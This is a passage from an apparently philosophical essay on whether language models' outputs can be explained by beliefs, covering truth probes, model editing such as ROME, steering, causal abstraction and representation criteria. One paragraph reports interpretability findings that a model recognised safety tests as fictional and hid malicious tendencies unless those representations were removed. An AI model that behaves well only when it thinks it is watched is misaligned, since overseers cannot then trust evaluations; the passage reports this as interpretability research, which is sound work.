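| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
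|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The confidence loss pushes the probe towards extreme answers even if the model is unsure, so the probe's outputs can't be the model's degrees of belief. At best they show which statements the model believes outright.

Burns and colleagues reported accuracy often above 80%, and slightly higher than that of the models' own answers. This suggested that a model could represent a statement as true while writing that it was false. But accuracy varied a lot between models. It was 84.8% for UnifiedQA and 62.1% for GPT-J, the only model they tested with the same basic design as today's chatbots.

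When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b with simple statements and their negations, the losses were very low, but accuracy was between 50% and 57%, where 50% was the lowest possible score. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for statements with one. It had learned to detect the word "not", which keeps both penalties low whether or not the statements are true. Burns and colleagues had anticipated this problem and adjusted the activations to hide which statement in each pair was negated, but that adjustment didn't work here.

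A better adjustment might work, but Levinstein and Herrmann's deeper objection is that too many things besides truth have the required structure. For any statement x, the probability that x is both true and commonly believed also adds up to 1 with the probability that x is false or not commonly believed. A probe could therefore be perfectly consistent while tracking popular opinion.

### What later probes can do

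In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) took the problem with negation into account, using very simple probes and including negated sentences and conjunctions in their data. Herrmann and Levinstein report that the truth direction sometimes differed even between positive and negated statements about the same cities. One explanation Marks and Tegmark considered is that models represent the truth of various types of statement but have no single representation of truth.

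Bao and colleagues argue that the earlier failures were mostly due to the models rather than the probes. They trained probes on positive statements and tested them on the negated versions, for six topics and eight models:

| Model | Topics on which the probes passed |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat versions | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned versions | 4 of 6 |
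| Llama-3.1-70B, base version | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned version | 6 of 6 |

More capable models gave better results, and among these models the type of probe made little difference. However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a pass, so a probe could pass while ranking a false statement above a true one nearly half the time.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) report in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the layer matters too. They trained probes at every layer of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From the fourth layer on, these probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning that they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time, as they would if they registered only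 whether the city and the country belong together. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled both forms well. Bao and colleagues' probes may have failed on two topics because they read the two versions of this model at layers 12 and 13, where, according to Poulis and colleagues, this change is still under way.

So the failure with "not" was not a permanent limit on probing. Poulis and colleagues even found that a probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96. Correct sums and correct geography share no obvious superficial feature.

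The probes did much worse when the model had to keep track of intermediate results. Some statements had the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on the same task with two cities scored 0.57 on these. A probe trained on the five-city statements themselves reached 0.82, so the activations carried information about which were true, but in a different form than for the two-city statements. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Poulis and colleagues didn't examine the models' answers, so they can't say whether a model failed to work out these sums or worked them out in a way the probe missed.

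The wording of the prompt also changed the truth direction. In one condition the model received only a statement about a city, and in another the prompt first asked whether the statement was correct. The truth directions in the two conditions were almost at right angles. A model's activations may therefore differ between merely processing a sentence and judging it, much as a person can read a sentence without asking whether it is true.

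A model may have a general representation of truth even if a probe trained on one subject fails on others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models have both general and specialised truth directions. A probe trained on one subject may pick up a mixture of the two and do badly on other subjects because of the specialised part. When the researchers trained a probe on all their subjects at once, they found a direction that worked for all of them.

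### When a representation counts as belief-like

In their later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein set out four conditions that a representation of truth should meet before we treat it as belief. Each condition is a matter of degree.

| Condition | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probe's readings are mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs | A pattern that has little connection with truth |
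| Coherence | The readings fit together across negations, combinations and rewordings | A detector of true statements that fails when they contain "not" |
| Uniformity | One method of reading works for all subjects | A pattern that marks truth for cities but not for numbers |
| Use | The model uses the representation, in the way appropriate to belief, to work out what to write | Information that a probe can find but that does nothing in the model |

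A pattern can meet the first three conditions without affecting the output. Only the use condition is directly relevant to whether a belief-like state caused an answer, because it is close to Woodward's requirement that intervening on the cause should change the effect.

A representation does not need to be accurate or uniform to cause an output either. A false belief can cause an answer as well as a true one. Herrmann and Levinstein include accuracy partly because true beliefs should help to explain why models are so successful, but that is different from explaining why a model wrote a particular word. They describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement, because without it researchers would not know where to look for beliefs on a new subject. A representation that marked truth only for statements about landmarks could still cause the model to write "Paris".

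Coherence matters more, because it is part of what gives a state its content. If a probe classifies both "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is not in Paris" as true, it is doubtful that the state it detects represents the tower as being in Paris, however that state affects the output.

Testing whether a model uses a representation is harder with belief than with grammar. If a model receives the word "People" and researchers change its representation from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". A belief has no such fixed effect on the output. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs would help a model that is trying to deceive as much as one that is trying to inform, but the two would write different things.

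One proposed test is whether a model's performance gets worse when one of its beliefs becomes less accurate. For example, researchers could ask a model which of two record players to buy to save money, when one costs $50 and the other $75. If they changed its representation of "75 is bigger than 50" from true to false, it should start to recommend the $75 player as the cheaper one. That answer would be wrong, but it would make sense given the new belief.

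### From truth to thoughts

A truth probe needs a complete statement, which limits its use in explaining a one-word answer. A researcher would run "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" through the model and apply the probe to the activations at the end. But the model produced "Paris" in a different run, with different activations, when its input was only "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". If the probe classifies the full statement as true, this is evidence that the weights store something about the tower's location, but it doesn't identify the state that produced the answer.

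Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes dispositional attitudes from occurrent ones. Someone who is asleep still has the dispositional belief that Paris is the capital of France, and she is in an occurrent state when she actively judges that it is. Chalmers says that a neural network's weights would encode dispositional attitudes and its activations would encode occurrent ones. A probe reads activations, so what it finds is closer to a judgement than to a standing belief.

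Chalmers wants researchers to describe AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is so. The long-term goal of this programme, which he calls propositional interpretability, is a "thought log", a running record of a system's most important attitudes. In his chess example, the log would record the goal of winning, a judgement with 0.8 confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. An extended log would also record which attitudes led to which others, so researchers could see which reason the system acted on. Davidson thought an explanation of action must identify that reason.

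Chalmers expects this to take decades, and he names several obstacles:

- Researchers have to train a probe for each proposition in advance, so a log built from probes could never contain a thought that nobody had anticipated.
- Training a probe requires knowing whether the proposition is true. This is easy for the position of pieces in a board game but much harder for most of the real world.
- A representation of an outcome could belong to a belief or a goal. It matters a great deal whether a system believes that a group of people is often denied loans or has this as its aim, and truth probes look only for belief.
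- Nobody has a complete theory of what gives a state its content, and probes on their own provide evidence only about the information that the state carries, not about how the system uses it.
- If content depends on the surroundings, as in the case of Williamson's pilots, then activations alone can't settle what a state represents.

Chalmers replies to the last of these that researchers could include facts about the environment where they know them, and otherwise rely on descriptions that depend less on the surroundings, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". This seems good enough for explaining which word a model writes.

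Another difficulty is that we can identify the concepts in a thought without knowing what the thought is. Researchers at Anthropic used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to describe one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet in terms of 34 million possible features, only about 100 of which are active at a time. Many of these features seem to correspond to concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. But if the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

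Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues (2024) that partly solves this problem. They gave a model short texts about people and the countries they live in. One probe detected the names, another detected the countries, and a third identified which name the model had linked to which country. From the combined results, the researchers could tell, for example, that the model represented Greg as living in Italy. This method is more useful than a truth probe for explaining why a model outputs "Paris", because it identifies who lives where instead of classifying a finished statement. But it works only for the kinds of fact the researchers designed the probes to detect.

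### Information that a model has but doesn't use

Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the gap between information and belief with a man who forecasts share prices by predicting the opposite of whatever his uncle predicts, because his uncle is reliably wrong. The nephew's forecasts are excellent and depend entirely on what his uncle says, but his uncle believes the opposite and buys shares accordingly. A probe can resemble the nephew, because it can learn any rule that turns activations into correct labels, whether or not the model does anything similar.

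A tiny invented model shows how complete the gap can be. It has two activations, h₁ and h₂, and judges statements by this rule:

score for "true" − score for "false" = 3h₁ + 0h₂

Suppose that activation h₂ is 1 when a statement is true and −1 when it is false, while activation h₁ depends only on how formal the wording is, and that the model's answer depends only on h₁. A probe that reads h₂ will always be right about whether the statement is true, but changing h₂ would not change the answer. It would therefore be wrong to explain the answer by the information in h₂, even though that information is there.

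Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, report what looks like a real case. They used 80 questions about cause and effect whose premises contradict common sense, for example that smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained a probe on similar questions whose premises agree with common sense. For each of the 80 questions, they compared the probe's reading of the activations with the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No" in the same run. Across nine models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe was right at least 97% of the time, while the models' own answers were right between 35% and 53% of the time.

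Ding and Zhang conclude that the activations encode the answer that the premises support, while the model's written answer reverts to common sense. If so, many explanations of these answers that cite the model's beliefs would be false, because the model would have a belief-like state in favour of "No" while something else caused it to write "Yes".

The figures don't quite fit this account. A model that always reverted to common sense would get nearly every question wrong, because the correct answers were chosen to contradict it, but the scores were near 50%. Two of the models answered "Yes" to all 80 questions and scored 47.5% because "Yes" was the correct answer to 38 of them. In those models at least, a tendency to answer "Yes", rather than common sense, seems to compete with belief in determining the output.

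Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the labels were partly mixed up with the format of the questions, so the probe may owe some of its success to the format. When they reworded the questions in five ways, a new probe for each wording was at least 95% accurate, but probes trained on one wording averaged only 67% on the others, and some did no better than chance. They therefore rely on a better controlled test, which separates direct causes from mere correlations and common causes. This test gives the best evidence for the probe, but in it the gap between the probe and the model's own yes-or-no answers disappeared, because both were right every time on a model with 14 billion parameters.

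The models can use the information in the original questions. When Ding and Zhang asked a 7-billion-parameter model to choose between option A, that the first thing causes the second, and option B, that the second causes the first, it was right 99% of the time. In the same comparison, it scored 26% on plain yes-or-no questions.

Ding and Zhang also computed a direction from the differences between pairs of opposite questions and removed it from this model's activations. In 30 commonsense pairs, this eliminated 96% of the difference between the next-word probabilities for the two questions, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. So the model uses this direction, unlike the invented model, where h₂ had no effect on the output. But when they shifted the activations along the direction without changing anything else, they found no reliable change in how often the model answered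 correctly. With only 80 questions, they could have missed a change of less than about ten percentage points.

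## What happens when a model's internal states are changed

A probe can find information in a model even if the model doesn't use that information to produce its output. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change some of the numbers inside the model and check whether its output changes.

### Swapping, steering and editing

Suppose a researcher wants to know which part of the processing makes a model write "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". She first runs the model on "The Colosseum is in the city of" and saves the activations for "Colosseum" at one layer. Then she runs the Eiffel Tower prompt, replacing the activations for "Tower" at the same layer with the saved ones. This shows what the model would have written if that state had come from the Colosseum prompt. If it now writes "Rome", its output depends on the state she replaced.

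Suppose a researcher replaces a model's activations on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower with activations saved from a prompt about the Colosseum, and the model then says the tower is in Rome. The saved activations carry everything the model has worked out about the Colosseum, including its age and its gladiators, so the model may be continuing as if the prompt had been about the Colosseum. The result therefore doesn't show that the replaced state represents where the Eiffel Tower is. To test for a belief about the tower, the researcher would have to swap only the part that carries the location, then check that the model still describes an iron tower. Swapping the activations at the end of the last layer would be even less informative, because they already determine the probabilities of the next word, and the output would change whatever the model believed.

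Steering means adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original list of activations, v is a direction, such as a truth direction found by a probe, and α sets how far the activations move along v. The earlier two-activation probe, with weights (2, −1), gave a statement with activations (−0.5, 1) a 0.12 chance of being true. Adding 0.8 times (2, −1) moves the activations to (1.1, 0.2) and raises the probe's reading to 0.88. This rise is uninformative because moving the activations along the probe's own direction always changes its reading, so researchers need to check whether the model's answer changes too.

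Steering tests what the model would have written if its state had been further along one direction and otherwise the same. Too large a change can produce a state that no prompt would, and strange output may then show only that the model no longer works properly. A change of the same size in a random direction, like the one Ding and Zhang used, is a useful comparison.

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues used steering to make language models answer questions more truthfully. They applied the same push to the models' internal states for every question. A single push can't supply the answers to hundreds of different questions, so the models must already have had much of the information. The push seems more likely to have changed how readily they expressed it than what they believed. In Davidson's terms, steering towards truthfulness may act on whatever plays the part of the desire rather than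 the belief.

Editing changes the weights instead of the activations, so its effects last beyond a single run. It tests what the model would write in response to any prompt if it had stored a different fact. In Chalmers's terms, swapping and steering change something like a passing judgement, while editing changes something like a standing belief.

### When the output is partly random

Suppose a model wrote "Paris", and after a swap of its internal state it writes "Rome". The swap may have caused the change, but so may a different random draw when the program picked the word. It isn't obvious what the model would have written if only its internal state had been different.

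*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2026) examines this problem for changes to the prompt. At a temperature of zero, the same prompt always gives the same output, so we can find out what the model would have written in response to another prompt by running the model on that prompt. At higher temperatures, some researchers have proposed keeping the random part of the process fixed while changing the prompt. Beckers shows that the model's probabilities don't determine what the output would then be.

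Here is an invented case based on one of his examples. A model has a 30% chance of writing "Paris" in response to prompt A and a 50% chance in response to prompt B. Two programs could turn random draws into words in these ways:

| Words that the draw would produce | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" for both prompts | 30% | 0% |
| "Paris" for prompt A only | 0% | 30% |
| "Paris" for prompt B only | 20% | 50% |
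| "Paris" for neither | 50% | 20% |

Both programs give the right probabilities for each prompt. Suppose the model received prompt A and wrote "Paris". The same draw would certainly have produced "Paris" in response to prompt B with program 1, but not with program 2.

Beckers therefore treats each word as a genuinely random choice with the probabilities that the model computes. On this view, the actual output has no bearing on what the model might have written in response to a different prompt:

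Pr(it would have written y* in response to x*, given that it wrote y in response to x) = Pr(y* | x*)

This holds because the probabilities for each new token depend on all the preceding text, including the prompt. A different prompt therefore replaces the distribution for every later token. We can find the probabilities by running the model on x*, many times if necessary, without knowing how the program makes its random choices.

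The alternative can make counterfactual outputs depend on irrelevant facts. If the program uses the current time to produce its random numbers, what the model would have written in response to another prompt could depend on whether someone asked on Tuesday or Wednesday. Other methods favour counterfactual outputs that stay close to the actual one. Beckers grants that this is useful for some purposes but thinks it makes good explanations harder to find, because such explanations often depend on small changes to the input that greatly change the output.

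Beckers leaves changes to a model's parameters for future work, but the same approach seems right for them. Everything before the random draw is deterministic, so a swap or an edit has a definite effect on the probabilities. If replacing a state cuts the chance of "Paris" from 94% to 3%, that is a clear result. The model writing "Rome" after the swap is not a clear result if "Rome" had a 5% chance anyway.

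Explanations should therefore address the probability of an output. A belief-like state may explain why "Paris" was very likely, but not the result of a particular random draw.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

The best-known edits come from Meng and colleagues (2022). *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes how they first looked for where the model GPT-J stores facts. Using a procedure called causal tracing, they corrupted the activations until the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original values piece by piece until the answer returned. This pointed to certain multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, in the middle layers. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token's numbers separately, after attention has brought in information from other tokens.

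Meng and colleagues suggested that these MLPs work like a table of keys and values. When the model processes "Eiffel Tower", the activations at "Tower" act as a key, and the MLP returns a value that encodes properties of the tower, such as its location. Their editing method, ROME, changes the weights so that the same key returns a new value.

A simplified version of the edit shows why it can affect some prompts and not others. Let W be the table of weights, k the key for the Eiffel Tower and v* the new value. The edited weights are:

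W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

With these weights, key k returns exactly v*. Any other key q returns its old value plus a fraction (k · q) / (k · k) of the change. Suppose k is (1, 0). A reworded prompt about the Eiffel Tower might produce the key (0.9, 0.2) and receive 90% of the change, while a prompt about another landmark might produce the key (0.1, 1) and receive 10%. How far an edit spreads therefore depends on which prompts already produce keys similar to k.

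Meng and colleagues checked whether an edit carried over to paraphrases (generalisation) and left unrelated facts alone (specificity). Budding reports that generalisation was high and specificity relatively high, though neither was perfect. After one edit put the tower in Berlin, the model wrote that someone walking to it would pass the Brandenburg Gate. This is more impressive than a change in one memorised sentence, because the model combined the new location with other information about Berlin.

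Hase and colleagues (2023) replicated these results and found that editing layers other than the one identified by causal tracing changed the model's answer about as effectively. The layer where a fact appears to be stored is therefore a poor guide to where an edit will work.

This makes sense if tracing and editing test different things. Tracing tests whether restoring a state brings back the old answer after damage elsewhere, while editing tests whether new weights at some point can produce a new answer. A strong edit could override a fact stored elsewhere in the model, so a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored at the edited point.

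This doesn't rule out a belief explanation, since a belief need not occupy one layer, and Budding notes that a network may store a fact redundantly across several. But it does weaken the inference from a successful edit to a claim about the original model. The edit shows that the weights it changed can control the answer, but not that their old values made the model write "Paris".

Later critics have raised the same worry about intervention methods in general. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) mentions concerns that these methods can put new information into a network instead of revealing what it was already using.

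### Tacit knowledge

Budding uses the editing results to argue that language models can have tacit knowledge, as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. Davies placed tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A program has explicit knowledge that Paris is the capital of France if its database contains that sentence. Conformity requires only that a system's outputs match the rule. An image classifier that tells cats from dogs might conform equally well to a rule about ears and a rule about pupils, so its outputs may not show which one it uses.

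Chomsky's claim that people tacitly know the grammar of their language raised a similar problem. Quine asked how anyone could tell which of the many sets of rules that fit a speaker's behaviour actually guides her. Davies's answer is to look at the causal structure inside the system. Budding sets out his three constraints on tacit knowledge:

- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs have meanings, as sentences about landmarks do.
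- Causal systematicity: whenever several inputs lead to outputs according to a common pattern of meaning, a common mechanism inside the system is responsible.
- Syntactic structure: inputs with similar meanings share some physical property that makes the system process them through that mechanism.

Causal systematicity does most of the work. Suppose three networks all place the Eiffel Tower and the Sacré-Cœur in Paris. One has a separate mechanism for each landmark. Another has memorised every prompt separately. The third has one mechanism for everything in Paris. A researcher changes whatever leads from "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "Paris", so that the output becomes "Rome". The networks then give different answers to other prompts:

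| Prompt | One mechanism per landmark | One per prompt | One per city |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in" | Rome | Rome | Rome |
| "To see the Eiffel Tower, go to" | Rome | Paris | Rome |
| "The Sacré-Cœur is in" | Paris | Paris | Rome |

Only the network with one mechanism per landmark has the structure required for tacit knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is. To identify it, a researcher has to measure both generalisation (second row), which distinguishes it from the network that memorised each prompt, and specificity (third row), which distinguishes it from the one that treats everything in Paris alike.

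Davies thought neural networks could not satisfy the third constraint, because they represent a word differently in different contexts. The pattern of activations for "coffee" may differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be no single property that is present whenever the word appears. Budding replies that similar patterns are enough. Language models represent words with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers, so they can process those words in similar ways.

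But similarity alone can't guarantee this. The Eiffel Tower and Tokyo Tower are similar in many ways, and a model may represent them similarly, but it has to place them in different cities. Budding's stronger evidence is that edits generalise to paraphrases, which suggests that different prompts about the Eiffel Tower go through shared processing.

She takes the editing results as preliminary evidence that some models satisfy all three constraints. In her doctoral thesis, *What do language models know when they know language?* (2025), she develops criteria for such interventions from Woodward's account of causation, and again calls the evidence convincing but preliminary.

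If one edit changes all of a model's answers about a fact, that seems to be evidence that the answers had a common cause, although the findings of Hase and colleagues leave a gap in this argument. If all prompts about the Eiffel Tower pass through a certain layer, a strong edit there could change all the answers even if the model originally had several separate routes from the tower to "Paris". The edit would then have created a common cause instead of finding one. A better test would be to remove the stored information without replacing it. If one small removal left the model unable to give the tower's location however the question was worded, but still able to say what the tower is made of, the original answers would be much more likely to have had a common cause.

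### Is it knowledge?

Budding acknowledges that it is controversial to call tacit knowledge "knowledge". Someone who knows the capital of France has the concept of a capital, whereas a speaker can follow a rule of grammar without having the concepts needed to state it. Gareth Evans and Davies also observed that people can use their beliefs for many purposes, while tacit knowledge of grammar does little except help them speak and understand. Budding keeps the word "knowledge" because others have used it, and sets aside whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in any stronger sense.

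The point about range is less serious for facts about landmarks than for grammar. If changing one stored fact alters a model's answers about walking routes as well as cities, the model uses that fact for more than one kind of question. Such a state would meet more of the functionalist's requirements for belief than a rule of grammar does.

The more serious difficulty is that none of Davies's three constraints requires truth. After a successful edit, a common mechanism could lead a model from every prompt about the Eiffel Tower to "Rome". The model would satisfy the constraints as well as it did before, but nobody can know that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, so "tacit belief" would be a better name for what the constraints describe. If Budding is right, a model's belief-like state that meets them plays a real part in explaining a family of outputs, but meeting them is no reason to say that the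 model knows something rather than believes it.

The constraints don't require the common mechanism to represent anything. Budding follows Davies in assigning meanings to the inputs and outputs, and leaves open whether the mechanism between them has a meaning researchers could describe. Tacit knowledge could therefore explain why a model's answers change together without showing that a state with the content "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" produces them.

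### Matching a causal story to a network

A researcher who thinks a model contains a state with a particular content can express this hypothesis as a small algorithm and test whether the network behaves as if it were running that algorithm. If changes to the network have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

Sutter and colleagues use this example: "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The next word should be "Juana". An algorithm could get this right with one internal variable that records the order of the names. It would output the first name if the giver was mentioned second, and the second name if the giver was mentioned first.

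The test works as follows:

1. The researcher guesses which part of the activations holds the variable.
2. She takes a second sentence in which the first person does the giving, and copies that part of its activations into the run about Juana and Kristi.
3. The algorithm, with its variable changed in the same way, now outputs "Kristi". She checks whether the network does too.
4. She repeats this for many pairs of sentences. The proportion of matches is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

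The variable may not correspond to particular activations. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that transforms the activations so that the variable has its own set of numbers. They swap those numbers and then apply the map in reverse. In a common method, a computer searches for the map that makes the network match the algorithm as often as possible.

Most researchers allow only linear maps, which for this purpose amount to rotations and reflections of the space of activations. But the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity, and some information in networks does not seem to be arranged linearly. Sutter and colleagues proved that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, under some fairly weak assumptions. The most important are that each layer's activations preserve all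 information about the input, and that they can be set to produce any possible output.

Roughly, the proof is that if every input produces different activations, a flexible enough map can identify both inputs from their activations, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and produce activations that make the network give the same output. The map then computes the algorithm that the network was supposed to compute.

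The proof doesn't guarantee that anyone could find such a map from a limited number of examples, but experiments suggest that this is often possible. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Of those they describe, only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned to complete sentences like the one about Juana. But with non-linear maps, the algorithm matched models of every size. It even matched untrained models with random weights, with 100% accuracy on sentences not used to fit the map.

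Linear maps separated trained models from untrained ones much better. For the model with 410 million parameters, they matched the algorithm almost perfectly only after full training. Simple non-linear maps also matched it better as training went on.

Intervention alone doesn't remove the difficulty that arises with flexible probes. A sufficiently flexible map could make it look as if a model represents the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome when the map has only found activations that lead to "Rome". Restricting the map to linear functions helps only if models arrange the relevant information linearly, which needs separate evidence. Two useful checks are comparing the results with those from a random network and using the map for something it was not fitted to do. If a researcher fitted it on questions about cities, swapping the same activations should also change the model's answers about rivers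 and local languages.

### Concepts that a model could put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, uses directions that nobody has fitted to a particular causal story. The researchers wanted to identify concepts that a model is in a position to mention, whether or not it does so. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how much a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the final layer, at the same token and all later ones. They average this effect over a thousand prompts:

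J = average of (change in final activations / change in activations at this layer)

Combining J with the model's usual way of turning its final activations into word scores gives a direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along the direction for "Rome" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "Rome" now or later. The researchers use an average because they want to know what a state does across many contexts, and in any one prompt it might lead to "Rome" for reasons peculiar to that prompt.

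Researchers can then swap two concepts, such as "Paris" and "Rome". They measure how strongly the activations point in each concept's direction, exchange the two values and leave the rest of the activations unchanged. This is more selective than copying over all the activations from a prompt about the Colosseum. It tests what the model would have written if one concept had been active in place of the other.

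With these directions suppressed altogether, the model could still write fluently, parse its input and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. So these states contribute to the model's reasoning, though much of its processing doesn't depend on them.

In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model recognised that it was in a test. When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that it had otherwise concealed. It seems natural to explain this by saying that the model had behaved well partly because it believed it was being tested. The intervention supports the causal part of this explanation, since removing the representations sometimes changed the behaviour.

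In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it. Concepts such as "honest" and "integrity" had become active in those situations, and removing these concepts largely undid the improvement.

These results don't yet identify beliefs. The concept "fictional" could be active because the model represents its situation as fictional, or because it is considering whether it is. As with Chalmers's example of killing and humans, we can know which concepts are active without knowing what thought they belong to. The researchers also describe the lens as imperfect. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it would miss "Eiffel Tower" if the model's vocabulary splits the name into several tokens.

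The lens also labels a direction "Rome" because moving along it tends to make the model write "Rome", so seeing the model write that word isn't separate evidence that the state represents Rome. A more informative experiment would be to replace "Paris" with "Rome" and see whether the model starts to write about the Tiber.

### When the content explains the output

If changing a model's internal state changes its output, this shows that the state is a cause of the output. It doesn't by itself show that the state has this effect because of its content, just as a soprano singing a word can break a glass regardless of what the word means.

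Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three conditions that help to close this gap. Harding offers them as important parts of a theory of representation, not as a complete definition. Two of them, information and use, are much like those Millière and Buckner describe. The third, misrepresentation, requires that the pattern of activations could, at least in principle, represent the property incorrectly.

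A probe can test whether a system's activations contain a piece of information. To test whether the system uses that information, a researcher has to remove it while leaving everything else in the activations unchanged. If the system then performs worse at its task, it was using the information.

Harding points out that we don't know how the later layers of a model read the information, so removing what one probe detects may not be enough. The researcher should reduce it for every probe that is a plausible stand-in for those layers. Harding measures a probe's uncertainty by its entropy H, which for two options is:

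H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A probe that gives a 94% chance that the tower is in Paris and a 6% chance that it is in Rome has an entropy of about 0.33 bits. If the probe gives each city a 50% chance after the intervention, its entropy rises to 1 bit, the maximum. The intervention has to raise the entropy for every plausible probe. Deciding which probes are plausible is an open problem. Harding suggests preferring linear probes, and preferring small probes to larger ones that perform no better.

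Leaving everything else unchanged is also difficult. To choose between "waves" and "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us", a model may need to represent both that "man" is singular and that "man" is the subject. An intervention meant to remove only the information about number might also damage the information about grammatical structure. The model would then do worse, but this wouldn't show that it had been using the information about number.

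The misrepresentation condition connects a state most closely with content, since a belief must be capable of being false. In one of Harding's invented examples, the model BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. If so, the later layers worked normally but started from a mistaken representation, which explains the model's error.

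For the Eiffel Tower, this suggests replacing information rather than only removing it. If removing a state makes the model less likely to say "Paris", that state affects the answer. If replacing it with the state that normally goes with being in Rome makes the model name Italy as the country and the Tiber as the river, the model is treating the tower as being in Rome. A state that only pushed the model towards the word "Rome" would not produce these answers.

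*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to two parts of Harding's account. Harding's conditions concern how a system performs a particular task, so the same pattern might count as a representation for one task and not for another. This makes claims about representation less general, and so less useful for explaining behaviour. The paper also argues that a misrepresentation condition is unnecessary, because a false representation doesn't explain a failure without an account of how the system uses it.

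The objection about tasks is important for belief, because a state that represents the tower's location only when the model completes sentences ending in "in the city of" is much less like a belief than one that also affects its answers about travel. Researchers can address this by testing the same state on several tasks. The objection to the misrepresentation condition is less convincing here. Misrepresentation may explain nothing on its own, but unless a state could be wrong, it is hard to see why we should call it a belief about the tower rather than just a signal that correlates with certain words.

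Philosophers call the earlier difficulty about the frog, the flies and the bees the disjunction problem. It arises for a model if a state usually responds to mentions of the Eiffel Tower but sometimes to mentions of the replica in Las Vegas. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that what a representation is for also depends on the later parts of the system that use it. If those parts use the state to produce facts about the Seine and Gustave Eiffel, this favours the interpretation that the state represents the Paris tower and that responding to the replica is an error.

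Interventions are a good way to find out how later layers use a state, so they can provide some of the evidence about its content as well as its effects. But a single change to a single answer provides very little of that evidence.

The edits to GPT-J changed its answers to several wordings of a question, left most other facts alone and, in the Berlin example, affected what the model wrote about a walk through the city. If results like these held for many ways of changing the stored location, "it wrote 'Paris' because it represented the tower as being in Paris" would be a better explanation than any list of the weights involved. But most experiments change a representation in only one way and check whether the output changes as expected. A state like those in model B could also pass that test.

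## What behaviour across many prompts shows, and whose belief it would be

Researchers use probes and interventions to look for beliefs inside a model. Dispositionalists, and others who identify belief with a pattern of behaviour, would instead look at what the model writes in response to many different prompts.

### Belief as a pattern

DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* describes the best-known version of this view, Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". An observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. According to interpretivism, a system has certain beliefs and desires if attributing them makes sense of its behaviour and predicts it well in a wide range of cases. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argued that a pattern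 in behaviour is real if describing it takes less information than listing every detail. For example, "It answers as if the tower were in Paris" is far shorter than a list of a model's answers to ten thousand prompts.

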